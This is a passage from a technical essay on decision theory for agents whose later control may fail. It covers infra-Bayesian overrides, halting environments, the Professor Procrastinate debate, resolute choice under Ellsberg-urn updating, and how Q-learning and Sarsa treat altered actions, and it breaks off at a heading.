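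To prove that a best policy exists, Appel also needs a continuity condition, which says that changes to a policy in the distant future must have only a small effect now. For example, a host can consider whether a guest would refuse on each of the next hundred evenings, but he can't pour weak drinks only for guests who would refuse forever. Under this condition, the agent picks the policy with the best worst case over any finite collection of policy-dependent environments.

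These results assume the agent already has the right hypothesis. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* treats counterfactual mugging and several versions of Newcomb's problem as situations an agent meets repeatedly and has to learn about.

### Overrides and wrong predictions

Kosoy and Appel developed this theory for predictors and for worlds too complex to model, not for agents that lose control of themselves. Applying it to impairment takes further steps, and the derivation below is new, though it starts from their definitions.

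An override of unknown strength needs no Nirvana. Suppose a drinker intends act $b$, and with probability $q$ something else decides what he does. Earlier we assumed that a coin flip takes over. If he has no idea what takes over, it could be any distribution $\rho$ over the two acts, and the chance that he executes act $a$ is

$$\kappa(a\mid \text{drunk},b)=(1-q)\,\mathbf{1}[a=b]+q\,\rho(a),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the acts are the same and 0 otherwise. Each choice of $q$ and $\rho$ gives an ordinary environment that responds to his intentions. If he knows only that $q$ is at most 0.3, the worst case has $q=0.3$ and a $\rho$ that always picks the bad act. Drinking is then worth $2+0.7\cdot 10=9$, and he abstains. Under the coin-flip assumption the same range of $q$ would have given at least 10.5, and he would have drunk.

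The drinker thus allows for a new decision rule without knowing what the rule is. This partly answers a question Everitt and colleagues left open, since their agent had to know which policy each action would install. But the drinker has to prepare for a drunken self that always does the wrong thing. If he knows that his drunken self does the good act at least half the time, he can restrict $\rho$ accordingly, and the value returns to 10.5.

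Both parts of the theory are needed when damage depends on what the agent would have done. Suppose the host again offers a second glass to one drinker in ten, and a coin flip decides what a drinker does once he loses control. The guest knows only that $q$ is between 0.1 and 0.3 for a weak drink and between 0.5 and 1 for a strong one, so he now has a range of environments for each written-in policy. Nirvana eliminates those with the wrong policy. The minimum value over the rest is $12-5(0.3)=10.5$ for a refuser and $12-5(1)=7$ for an accepter, so he drinks and refuses the second glass if it is offered.

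This works only if Nirvana depends on the guest's intended actions. When he does the bad act by accident, his executed action differs from the written-in policy. If that counted as a deviation, every lapse would bring an infinite reward, so environments in which lapses happen would not lower the minimum. For an override with $q$ anywhere from 0 to 0.3, the minimum would be at $q=0$, and the guest would value drinking at 12, like an agent that plans as if its control were secure. If $q$ were known to be at least 0.1, he would expect an infinite reward from getting drunk.

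Appel makes the same separation in a version of Newcomb's problem where a coin sometimes makes the agent do the opposite of what it intends. The predictor guesses the agent's intention, and the agent reaches Nirvana only if that guess is wrong. The agent must therefore keep a reliable record of its intentions or recompute them as hardened AIXI does.

The distinction matters for the swimmer on the island. Suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance that he would sink. If he doubts that he would choose to swim, the doubt belongs to a hypothesis that mispredicts him. Nirvana removes it, so he values the plan to jump and swim at 10 and jumps. If he instead thinks that cold water might paralyse him, the doubt describes an override and must stay, which makes jumping worth only 4. An agent that merely predicts its own actions would expect the same behavior in both cases. Hardened AIXI can also tell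 them apart, so the gain over it is in cases like the host's, where the environment responds to the policy.

Permanent damage can turn a harmless-looking problem into an acausal one. An inspector might read a robot's policy and destroy its controller if the robot would disobey a certain order. A robot wrongly judged disobedient would never receive the order, so it could never show that it would have obeyed. With Nirvana alone, obedient and disobedient robots would both have to plan for destruction. The hypothesis must either allow some chance that the order comes before the destruction or state directly what happens to each kind of robot.

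### Copied and erased memories

Kosoy uses the same construction for robots whose environment can copy them or delete parts of their memories. Her simplest example involves only copying. A robot in state A moves to state B, while a robot in state B becomes two robots, one in A and one in B, both of which remember everything so far. If we start with a single robot in A, half of the robots after two steps remember the sequence A, B, A. After three steps, only a third have memories that begin that way, so no single distribution over histories is right for a randomly chosen robot at both times.

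In this example the proportions settle down, and an ordinary hypothesis is accurate in the long run. This can fail if the robots' actions affect the copying. Suppose one action sends a robot to A or B with equal probability. If every robot then takes an action that duplicates the robots in A, two thirds of the resulting robots remember having gone to A. If the second action duplicates the robots in B instead, only one third do. The odds that a robot would infer for the first action depend on what robots do afterwards, so copying makes the environment look policy-dependent.

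In Kosoy's hypothesis, the agent has Knightian uncertainty about a time $n$ and about its own policy up to that time. For each combination of time and policy, the environment simulates the whole population up to time $n$, picks one robot's history at random and plays it back to the agent. The agent reaches Nirvana, which here is a reward of 1, if it departs from the assumed policy or reaches the end of the history. If robots can learn this hypothesis, the average robot in a late population should do nearly as well as the hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy conjectures that this guarantee equals the best average any policy could achieve. To handle erased memories, she suggests letting a policy depend on the robot's present memory state, so that the robot doesn't have to trust that its memory is complete.

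### Histories that may end

Damage can also stop an agent altogether. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this possibility for AIXI, whose hypotheses include programs that may stop producing output. Such a program $\nu$ gives the possible continuations of a history $x$ less probability in total than $x$ itself has. The missing amount is

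$$L_\nu(x)=\nu(x)-\sum_{a}\nu(xa),$$

where $a$ here stands for any possible next symbol in the history. Earlier work often treated $L_\nu(x)$ as the probability that the agent dies after $x$. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They suggest that one can equally well treat it as ignorance about what happens next. The program then represents a credal set, which contains every way of distributing the missing probability over the continuations of $x$.

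The Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value, gives the value of such a set, which here is the minimum over the set. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death with no further reward. Both interpretations then give AIXI's usual values.

The death and ignorance interpretations differ when 0 is not a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Step $t$ has discount weight $2^{-t}$. If ending means death, always taking action 2 is worth $2/3$ and always taking action 1 is worth 1. If ending means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 at each step, the smallest possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this makes always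 taking action 2 worth more than $2/3$. Its value is $4/3$, so action 2 becomes the better choice.

By contrast, an agent whose rewards lie between −1 and 0 does best by dying at once, if death means that the rewards stop. If the agent instead treats the missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst, it expects −1 at every later step and has no such incentive. Pessimism also has a computational advantage for suitable utility functions, since a program can approximate the resulting values ever more closely from below. But Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and they leave open whether a principled way to redistribute the missing probability would be better.

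### An experiment with Newcomb's problem

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems without changing states, and ran it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box always holds 1, and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent chooses a probability $p$ of taking only the opaque box. The predictor has accuracy $\alpha$, reads $p$, and predicts that the agent will take one box with probability $p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$. The expected payoff is therefore

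$$10\,\big[p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\big]+(1-p)\;=\;11-10\alpha+p\,(20\alpha-11).$$

The factor $20\alpha-11$ is positive when the accuracy $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55, so the agent should always take one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. At an accuracy of 0.9, for example, taking one box is worth 9 and taking both is worth 2. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent chose the better policy both above and below the threshold.

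The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn. Each policy has a single expected payoff, so taking the minimum over possibilities doesn't affect the choice, and any agent that compared policies with this formula would do as well. The experiment shows that the software can evaluate a policy-dependent environment, but it doesn't test whether an agent could discover that its environment is policy-dependent. Aryal and colleagues also tested their learner on bandits, which are repeated choices between actions with uncertain payoffs, including one with a disastrous trap. None of these experiments involves an agent whose control can fail, and there appears to be no published infra-Bayesian test of self-impairment.

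### Objections to the worst case

One bandit experiment illustrates the usual complaint about maximin. Two arms pay 1 or 0, and an unknown mechanism resets their chances of paying at every step. The chance lies between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It wouldn't switch even if the first arm paid more often for a thousand steps. Aryal and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the mechanism might be luring the agent towards the first arm. But if no such mechanism exists, the agent is ignoring useful evidence.

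Kosoy replies that the agent should combine the worst case with an ordinary prior over hypotheses, as in the earlier example of the drink with unknown contents. One hypothesis could have fixed chances for each arm, and an agent that gave it enough weight could learn from the payoffs. The same reply applies to suspicions about other agents. Suppose someone else picks every second digit in a stream, and the agent suspects that 1 is slightly more common among those digits. The agent would never bet on them if it assumed total ignorance about them. Appel expects that adding a hypothesis on which they are partly predictable would lead the agent to bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

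In some hypotheses in the prior, the agent is doomed whatever it does, for example because a meteor will destroy everything. Such a hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. Hypotheses in which the agent can limit the damage do affect it. One reader worried that an agent would burn all available energy to keep it from a hidden enemy. Appel answers by comparing expected losses. If burning the energy lowers value by 0.5 in a normal world and raises it by 0.5 in a world with the enemy, the agent leaves the energy alone as long as the normal world has more than half the weight.

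Another objection is that the problems about predictors don't require worst-case reasoning. An agent that maximised its best case would choose the same policies in Newcomb's problem if wrong predictions led to an infinite punishment. Kosoy accepts this, but she uses the worst case because it provides a guarantee that has no counterpart in best-case reasoning. If an agent can learn a class of hypotheses and is patient enough, then whenever one of them is true of the world, the agent does at least about as well as that hypothesis guarantees.

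The guarantee does not apply if the drinker's hypotheses omit the true override, but a drinker whose hypotheses allow any loss of control will always abstain. Maximin avoids an arbitrary choice of probabilities within a hypothesis, but the designer still has to choose which possibilities each hypothesis includes and how much weight it gets.

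## Whether to rely on a later self that may choose differently

The lapses discussed so far have mostly been accidents, such as a coin flip, a burst of radiation or paralysis in cold water. People also abandon plans by freely choosing something else when the time comes. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who foresees such a choice should plan around it. An agent with a credal set can face the same question without damage or weakness of will, because news can reverse its preferences.

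### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the standard example famous in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), adapting a case by Holly Smith. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student who is about to apply for jobs asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper. If Procrastinate accepts and writes the comments, the student gets an excellent job. If he declines, the student gets weaker comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If he accepts but doesn't write them, the student gets no job. He can write the comments, but if he accepts, he will freely put the work off until it is too late.

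Let these outcomes be worth 10, 5 and 0. The professor is right to doubt himself, although the swimmer on the island was wrong to do so when he faced the same payoffs.

Actualists hold that an agent should choose the act that would lead to the best outcome, given how the agent would actually behave afterwards. Accepting would lead to 0 and declining to 5, so the professor should decline. Possibilists hold that an agent should do its part in the best course of action it can carry out over its whole life. The professor should therefore accept, because his best course is to accept and write the comments. The two sides can agree about what he is able to do and what he would do, but they disagree about whether writing the comments counts as one of his options when he decides whether to accept.

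Actualists argue that following possibilism can lead to disaster. If the student's life depended on the comments, then according to possibilism the professor should still accept, even though the student would then die. A friend who knew the professor well would advise him to decline.

Possibilists reply that the professor has two kinds of obligation. He ought, unconditionally, to accept and write, but given that he won't write, he ought to decline. As for the friend, Fred Feldman answers that advisers should also do the best they can, which sometimes means giving false advice. If a child always does the opposite of what we tell him, and lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right. These replies are consistent, but they don't help the professor much, because he has to give the student one answer and only the conditional obligation is based on everything he knows.

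The case for actualism is stronger where only the agent's own interests are at stake. Baker, in *Knowing Yourself—And Giving Up on Your Own Agency in the Process*, gives the example of someone who often overeats. He would be better off keeping junk food at home and resisting it, because friends would visit more often, but he still shouldn't keep it there. Christopher Woodard makes the same point about a nervous flyer who would buy a plane ticket and then not board. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, answers that prudence, like morality, depends on what a person can control. By that standard the flyer ought to buy the ticket and board, so he ought to buy the ticket even though he will waste it.

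Possibilists object that actualism excuses people for their own vices. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today, because he would otherwise freely kill ten tomorrow.

Possibilism has a similar difficulty, as Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson showed. Andy could play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, and nothing else he could do would be better. But he won't give unless he spends tonight reading about the ethics of charity. Possibilism permits him to play video games, even though he won't donate if he does. Actualism requires him to read instead.

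Baker thinks that both sides refute each other, because ordinary morality contains three conflicting principles. The first is that a disposition to do wrong in some situation is a decisive reason to avoid that situation. The second is that a decisive moral reason to do something justifies doing it. The third is that nobody can justify a wrong by saying that he would otherwise have freely done something worse. Baker concludes that the everyday picture of the will is incoherent and needs revising.

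### Which later choices an agent can settle now

Jackson and Pargetter defended a version of actualism that tries to keep something of both answers. On their view, what someone ought to do depends on which options are being compared. The professor ought to decline if the options are accepting and declining, but he ought to accept and write if the options are complete courses of action. He can't do both, but they point out that he can still avoid doing anything wrong by accepting and writing. It would then be false that he wouldn't write after accepting, so he would no longer be obliged to decline.

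This answer depends on there being a definite fact about what the professor would do. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) considers a professor who is very likely, but not certain, to fail to write. If he has a 10% chance of writing, accepting has an expected value of 1, while declining is worth 5. Even if he accepts and does write, accepting was a bad gamble when he took it, so he was still obliged to decline. The paper concludes that he simply ought to decline, because people respond to reasons one act at a time and can't perform a whole sequence at once. Self-AIXI and the other agents that predict their own actions choose in the same way, maximising over the next action only.

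Comparing small sets of options also leads to odd verdicts. Suppose a man's best option is to go to work, his next best is to gamble at home, and he would kill someone if he did not gamble. Out of gambling and not gambling, he ought to gamble. Jackson and Pargetter can add that out of all three options he ought to go to work, but their theory doesn't determine which comparison should guide him. Baker also argues that people don't ordinarily judge what someone ought to do in this way.

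Holly Smith, writing as Holly Goldman, concluded that an agent shouldn't treat as given what it is freely doing at the moment of choice. In her example, a driver behind a truck in a tunnel is about to change lanes without accelerating, though it would be best to stay in her lane and not accelerate. Given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate, because that disrupts traffic less. Given that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane. If she does both, she accelerates in her lane and hits the truck. The formal agents in the earlier sections already meet Smith's condition, since each compares complete present actions and predicts only later ones.

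In Smith's revised theory, what an agent should do also depends on whether a present intention would be effective. Doug Portmore developed this idea into a view called securitism. Suppose the professor would write the comments if he decided today to accept and write them, but he is inclined to accept with no intention of writing them. According to securitism, he should decide to do both, because a decision today would secure the better outcome. According to a simpler actualism, he should decline, because if he accepted, he would do so in bad faith. If no decision today would change what he does at the deadline, he should decline under securitism too, because future actions he can't secure now are treated like someone else's.

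An agent that can name its next policy, as in the model by Everitt and colleagues, can secure its later choices. A professor with that power could accept and name a policy that writes, for a realistic value of 10. Without it, the realistic value of accepting is 0. Whether the realistic formula favors relying on a later self therefore depends on which later policies the agent's present action can bring about.

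### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists have studied the same problem in people whose preferences shift over time. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered consumers who give less weight to a pleasure the further off it is. Suppose someone gives weights of 1 to today, 0.5 to tomorrow and 0.4 to the day after, and can have either 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after. Today he values the later reward at $0.4\cdot 15=6$ and the earlier one at $0.5\cdot 10=5$, so he plans to wait. Tomorrow, using the same weights, he values the immediate reward at 10 and the later one at $0.5\cdot 15=7.5$. He therefore abandons his plan, although he has learned nothing new and made no mistake in his reasoning.

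Strotz proved that a person avoids all such reversals only by discounting at a constant rate, with weights 1, $k$, $k^2$ and so on. Value functions in reinforcement learning discount this way, with $\gamma$ in place of $k$. Soares's agent with the button instead uses weights of 1 up to its horizon and 0 beyond it.

Someone who doesn't notice the inconsistency keeps revising his plans and typically overspends. Someone who does notice has two strategies, according to Strotz. He can precommit by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Or he can accept that he won't follow some plans, and choose the best plan that he would follow.

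Peter Hammond's *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976) contrasted naive with sophisticated choice, and Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defended a third approach, resolute choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the differences with Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. He would most like to hear them and sail on untied, but he would rather reach home tied to the mast than stay on their island forever. If he sails past untied, however, he will want to stay.

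A naive Ulysses assumes that he can follow any path he can describe, so he sails untied and never gets home. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts what he will choose and has the crew tie him up. A resolute Ulysses sails untied, hears the song and keeps going because that was his plan. The professor can choose in any of these three ways, and each has a counterpart among the formal agents.

| Way of choosing | What the professor does | What he gets | Formal counterpart |
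|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accepts and doesn't write | 0 | An agent that plans by AIXI's formula or maximises the ignorant value |
| Sophisticated | Declines | 5 | An agent that maximises the realistic value, with a known or a learned policy |
| Resolute | Accepts and writes | 10 | An agent that chooses a whole policy at the start and keeps to it, as infra-Bayesian agents do |

These agents behave differently only if something would make the later choice depart from the plan. AIXI's trust in itself therefore does no harm while its controller is intact and its end date is fixed. AIXI works backwards from the end, but it isn't sophisticated, because it assumes its later choices instead of predicting them. Hardened AIXI combines the approaches by trusting its later intentions but predicting what will happen to them.

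Resolute and sophisticated agents agree more than they appear to in the table. If the professor's resolve would hold, he would write after accepting, and a sophisticated professor who knew this would accept too. If his resolve would fail, a professor who relies on it gets 0, just like a naive one. So the practical question is how a resolution made now could change a later choice. This is a question about psychology for a person, but for a designed agent it can be about the rule it uses to update its beliefs.

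### A reversal caused by news

Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins 1 regardless of its choice. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red and wins 1 if the bet is right.

Let $\theta$ be the chance of yellow, which can be anything from 0 to $2/3$. The agent's credal set has one distribution for each $\theta$, with a chance of $1/3$ for red and $2/3-\theta$ for black. The policy of betting on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, and the policy of betting on red wins if it is red or yellow. Before the draw, their lower expectations are

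$$\text{black: }\min_\theta\Big[\theta+\big(\tfrac23-\theta\big)\Big]=\tfrac23,\qquad \text{red: }\min_\theta\Big[\theta+\tfrac13\Big]=\tfrac13 .$$

A maximin agent therefore plans to bet on black. It then learns that the ball is not yellow. The obvious way to update is to condition every distribution in the set on this news. The chance of black becomes $(2/3-\theta)/(1-\theta)$, which ranges from $2/3$ down to 0. The chance of red becomes $(1/3)/(1-\theta)$, which ranges from $1/3$ up to 1. The lower expectation is now 0 for a bet on black and $1/3$ for a bet on red, so the agent bets on red. The policy it actually follows therefore guarantees only $1/3$.

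The agent has lost half its guarantee, even though it wasn't damaged, forgot nothing and kept the same tastes. After the news, the worst urn for a bet on black is the one with 60 yellow balls and no black ones. Before the draw, that urn didn't threaten the plan, because the ball would probably have been yellow and the agent would have won anyway. Fewer black balls meant more yellow ones, so the yellow prize and the bet on black offset each other's risk. An agent that conditions each distribution separately and then looks for the worst one ignores the yellow prize but still counts the risk it offset.

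This can't happen to an agent with a single distribution. For a fixed $\theta$, the chance of winning is $\theta + (1-\theta)p$, where $p$ is the chance of winning after "not yellow", so the bet that looks better after the news also looked better before it. With a set of distributions, the one that is worst for the whole plan can differ from the one that is worst for the part that remains after the news.

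Conditioning every distribution is only one way to update a credal set, and Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* that no single operation deserves to be called "the" update for imprecise probabilities. One alternative keeps only the distributions under which the news was most probable. This rule avoids the reversal here but causes one in a different problem. After "not yellow", the agent considers only the urn with 60 black balls and no yellow ones, in which black has a chance of $2/3$, so it keeps to its plan. If yellow paid nothing, however, red would guarantee $1/3$ beforehand and black 0, so the agent would plan to bet on red and then switch to black after learning "not yellow".

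### Ways to avoid or manage the reversal

Marciano Siniscalchi's *Dynamic Choice Under Ambiguity* (2011) analyses agents that follow Strotz's second strategy, which economists call consistent planning. The agent still updates as before, but it predicts its later choices and picks the best plan among those it will carry out. With Ellsberg's urn, it knows that it will bet on red, so it expects a guarantee of $1/3$. This prediction doesn't help if the bet is its only choice, but if it can act earlier, it would pay up to $1/3$ to have someone else place the bet on black for it.

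A resolute agent bets on black because it planned to, even though its updated beliefs favour red, and so keeps the guarantee of $2/3$. A critic can ask why a plan should outweigh the agent's current assessment of the same two bets. McClennen replies that an agent that can coordinate its choices over time does better, by its own standards, than one that can't. This is a good reason to become resolute, but the agent still has to set aside its updated preferences when it bets.

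Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003) removes the conflict by restricting the credal set. Their condition, called rectangularity, requires the set to contain every combination of a possible chance for the news with a possible distribution after the news. For the urn, the chance of yellow can be anything from 0 to $2/3$. After "not yellow", the chance of black, here called $\beta$, can also be anything from 0 to $2/3$. If we allow every combination, the policy of betting on black guarantees

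$$\min_{\theta,\beta}\big[\theta+(1-\theta)\beta\big]=0,$$

which occurs when $\theta$ and $\beta$ are both 0. Betting on red still guarantees $1/3$. The agent now prefers red before the draw as well as after it, so its preferences never reverse.

The agent has become consistent by giving up the better plan. The combination $\theta=0$ and $\beta=0$ describes an urn with 90 red balls, although the agent knows there are exactly 30. Epstein and Schneider distinguish the set of probability laws that an agent thinks possible from the set that represents its preferences, and only the second has to be rectangular. This explains how the second set can include an impossible urn, but the agent still gives up the guarantee of $2/3$ that it could have had by using the known number of red balls.

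Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what news the agent expects. If the agent were going to hear whether the ball was red, its original set would already be rectangular, because red has a chance of $1/3$ in every distribution and the set allows any split of the remaining $2/3$ between black and yellow. An agent that doesn't know which news it will get can't tell which combinations to include.

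### The infra-Bayesian update

The infra-Bayesian update keeps the original credal set. When an observation rules out some branches of the future, the agent adds the value of those branches to the constant in each member of the set, whereas conditioning discards that value.

Recall that each member is a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, worth $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[u]+b$. Let $L$ be 1 for histories that agree with the observation and 0 for the rest. In slightly different notation from that of Aryal and colleagues, the update is

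$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\longmapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,u]\big),$$

where $\mu L$ is the part of $\mu$ that agrees with the observation, without any rescaling. The new constant contains the utility that the agent would have expected from the branches that didn't happen.

For the urn, each pair starts with a weight of 1 and a constant of 0. After "not yellow", the remaining measure gives $1/3$ to red and $2/3-\theta$ to black. The lost branch had a chance of $\theta$ and would have paid 1, so the constant becomes $\theta$. The two bets are now worth

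$$\text{black: }\min_\theta\Big[\big(\tfrac23-\theta\big)+\theta\Big]=\tfrac23,\qquad \text{red: }\min_\theta\Big[\tfrac13+\theta\Big]=\tfrac13 .$$

The agent bets on black, as it planned. Aryal and colleagues finish the update by rescaling, so that a utility of 0 in every history has a value of 0 and a utility of 1 in every history has a value of 1. Both conditions already hold here, so rescaling changes nothing. In general, rescaling subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, so it can't change the ranking of the bets.

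Because the update maps straight lines to straight lines, the agent only has to track the extreme members of the set, which here are the urn with no yellow balls and the urn with 60.

| Update after "not yellow" | Bet | Value with no yellow balls | Value with 60 yellow balls | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition every distribution | Black | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Condition every distribution | Red | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
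| Infra-Bayesian | Black | 2/3 + 0 | 0 + 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Infra-Bayesian | Red | 1/3 + 0 | 1/3 + 2/3 | 1/3 |

The same argument works for any credal set. Before rescaling, a policy's updated value is

$$\min\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[L\,u]+b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,u]\Big)=\min\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[u]+b\big),$$

which is its value before the news. This holds if the constant records what the policy would have earned in the lost branches. The policy that was best at the start therefore stays best, and the agent carries it out without having to overrule its own preferences. In this respect the update answers the critic of resolute choice, since the agent's preferences after the news support the plan.

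The figure of $2/3$ is no longer a chance of winning. If the urn has no black balls, the bet on black is certain to lose, but the agent places it anyway because the plan was good for every urn it might have faced. The same attitude leads an agent to pay in counterfactual mugging. After the coin lands tails, an agent that pays still counts $0.5\cdot 100=50$ from the heads branch and subtracts $0.5\cdot 10=5$ for the payment, so its policy is worth 45, while a policy of refusing is worth 0.

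### Objections to choosing this way

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that these difficulties count against the whole approach. They say that if we accept Ellsberg's typical subjects as rational, we must also accept behavior that most economists would call absurd. Their main examples are avoiding free information and responding to sunk costs.

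The consistent planner avoids free information. If it had to bet before hearing the news, it would choose black and have a guarantee of $2/3$. If it hears the news first, its guarantee is $1/3$, so it would pay up to $1/3$ not to be told. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't mind hearing the news, but its choice afterwards depends on the prize for yellow, which looks irrelevant because the agent can no longer win it. If yellow had paid nothing, the constant would be 0 for every urn, and the agent would bet on red after the same news.

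Al-Najjar and Weinstein prefer to explain Ellsberg's results as mistakes. They argue that people bring habits that serve them well in ordinary life, such as distrusting a bet that someone else may know more about, into an experiment where those habits are out of place. An agent with a single distribution has none of these problems, but its choice may depend on an arbitrary distribution, as the drinker's did when he knew only a range for $q$.

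Siniscalchi replied in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009) that the supposedly absurd behavior reflects a reasonable trade-off. News is useful, but it also gives the agent an opportunity to abandon its plan. An agent that refuses news gives up information to stay committed to the plan, and it would have no reason to refuse if it could bind itself first. Klaus Nehring, in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), agreed with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguous information. He proposed that a rational agent should aim for robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity, and argued that such choices can legitimately depend on context and violate the usual consistency conditions.

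Siniscalchi's reply is convincing about information, since the same agent would gladly hear the news after placing its bet. The complaint about sunk costs is harder to settle. The yellow prize was part of what made the plan safe, so an agent that evaluates whole policies has a reason to take it into account, while an agent that cares only about what can still happen does not. The infra-Bayesian update is built for the first kind of agent and gives the second kind no argument for changing. It is also harder to use in practice, because the agent needs a utility function over entire histories and must work out what its policy would have earned in branches it never sees.

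### When the later self is damaged

Much of the dispute between actualists and possibilists disappears if the agent will be physically unable to follow through. Suppose an illness will leave the professor unable to write. He then can't both accept and write, so possibilists also tell him to decline, and he can't be accused of excusing his own vice. Baker, following Lloyd Humberstone, similarly distinguishes a bad temper from a pathology. Someone who treats his own bad temper as a fact about his surroundings is disowning choices that are his to make, but treating a pathology that way isn't obviously wrong.

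Damage that installs a different but competent decision rule is a less clear case. The later agent may be able to write the comments but choose not to. If the present agent can't influence that choice, it has no more control over it than over a colleague's. Securitism and the realistic value function both imply that the present agent should then treat the choice as outside its control.

A damaged agent cannot rely on resolve, because the part that would carry out the resolution is the part that fails. The infra-Bayesian update and rectangularity have the same limitation. The update changes what an intact agent will prefer after the news, and rectangularity makes an intact agent's preferences consistent, but a broken controller may not compute those preferences or act on them.

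We can see how much this matters by letting the update itself fail. Suppose the agent facing the urn intends to use the infra-Bayesian update, but with probability $q$ a fault makes it condition each distribution instead, and so bet on red. Its guarantee is then

$$\min_\theta\Big[(1-q)\cdot\tfrac23+q\big(\tfrac13+\theta\big)\Big]=\tfrac23-\tfrac q3 .$$

The agent should pay up to $q/3$ in advance for a device that places the bet on black. If $q=0$, the agent is fully resolute and needs no device, and if $q=1$, it is in the position of Siniscalchi's consistent planner and should pay up to $1/3$. Similarly, if the professor's resolve fails with probability $q$, accepting is worth $10(1-q)$, and he should decline when $q$ is above one half.

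Consistent planning and precommitment therefore remain useful under physical impairment, because the agent does both before the damage occurs. An infra-Bayesian agent can plan consistently if its hypotheses include the override, as in the earlier example of the drinker who doesn't know what will take over. Its update rule determines its intentions while it is intact, and its hypotheses about overrides account for the chance that it will do something else.

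Precommitment can also replace an unknown risk with a known one. Suppose the drinker asks a sober friend to make the later choice, and the friend picks the good act nine times in ten. Drinking is then worth $2+9=11$ whatever happens to the drinker's judgment. With $q=0.5$ he should take the drink, which was worth only 9.5 when he had to rely on himself. If he knows only that $q$ lies between 0.2 and 0.9, the friend raises the lowest value drinking can have from 7.5 to 11. But if $q$ were only 0.1, drinking without the friend would be worth 11.5, and he would lose 0.5 by giving up a choice he would probably have made well.

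## What learning algorithms do when their actions are altered

Whether the drinker should leave the later choice to a friend depends on how often his own judgment fails, and so far he has known either the odds of failure or their range. Many learning algorithms don't have this information. They try actions, collect rewards and keep a running estimate of what each action is worth. With some of these algorithms, the agent gives up drinking because its drunken evenings go badly, while with others it keeps drinking no matter how many bad evenings it has had. A single term in the rule that updates the estimates causes this difference.

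### Two updates after the same drink

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, one for each action $a$ in each state $s$. When the agent takes $a$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target. Q-learning computes the target from the best next action, and Sarsa from the next action $a'$ that the agent actually takes:

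$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b),\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a').$$

The name Sarsa lists what its update needs: state, action, reward, state, action.

Suppose the drinker's estimate for the drink is 10, the same as for abstaining. He already knows that the good act yields 10 and the bad act 0. Let $\alpha$ be 0.1, with no discounting. He drinks, gets the immediate 2, and then the coin flip makes him do the bad act. The new estimates for the drink are

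$$\text{Q-learning: } 10+0.1\,(2+10-10)=10.2,\qquad \text{Sarsa: } 10+0.1\,(2+0-10)=9.2 .$$

Q-learning has raised its estimate even though the evening went wrong, because its target uses the value of the best act available to him rather than the one he took. If he had taken the good act, both estimates would have moved to 10.2. With $q=0.5$, Sarsa's target averages 9.5, the realistic value of the drink, and its estimate settles there. Q-learning's target is always 12, so in the long run the Q-learning drinker keeps drinking, while the Sarsa drinker abstains.

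In most applications, it is an advantage that Q-learning does not account for the agent's own mistakes. A Q-learning agent can act at random and still learn the best policy for an agent in full control. Researchers call such an algorithm off-policy, and they call Sarsa on-policy because it evaluates the policy the agent is following.

All this holds if the drinker's record contains executed actions. From a record of intentions, Q-learning would arrive at 9.5 too.

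### Whisky and gold

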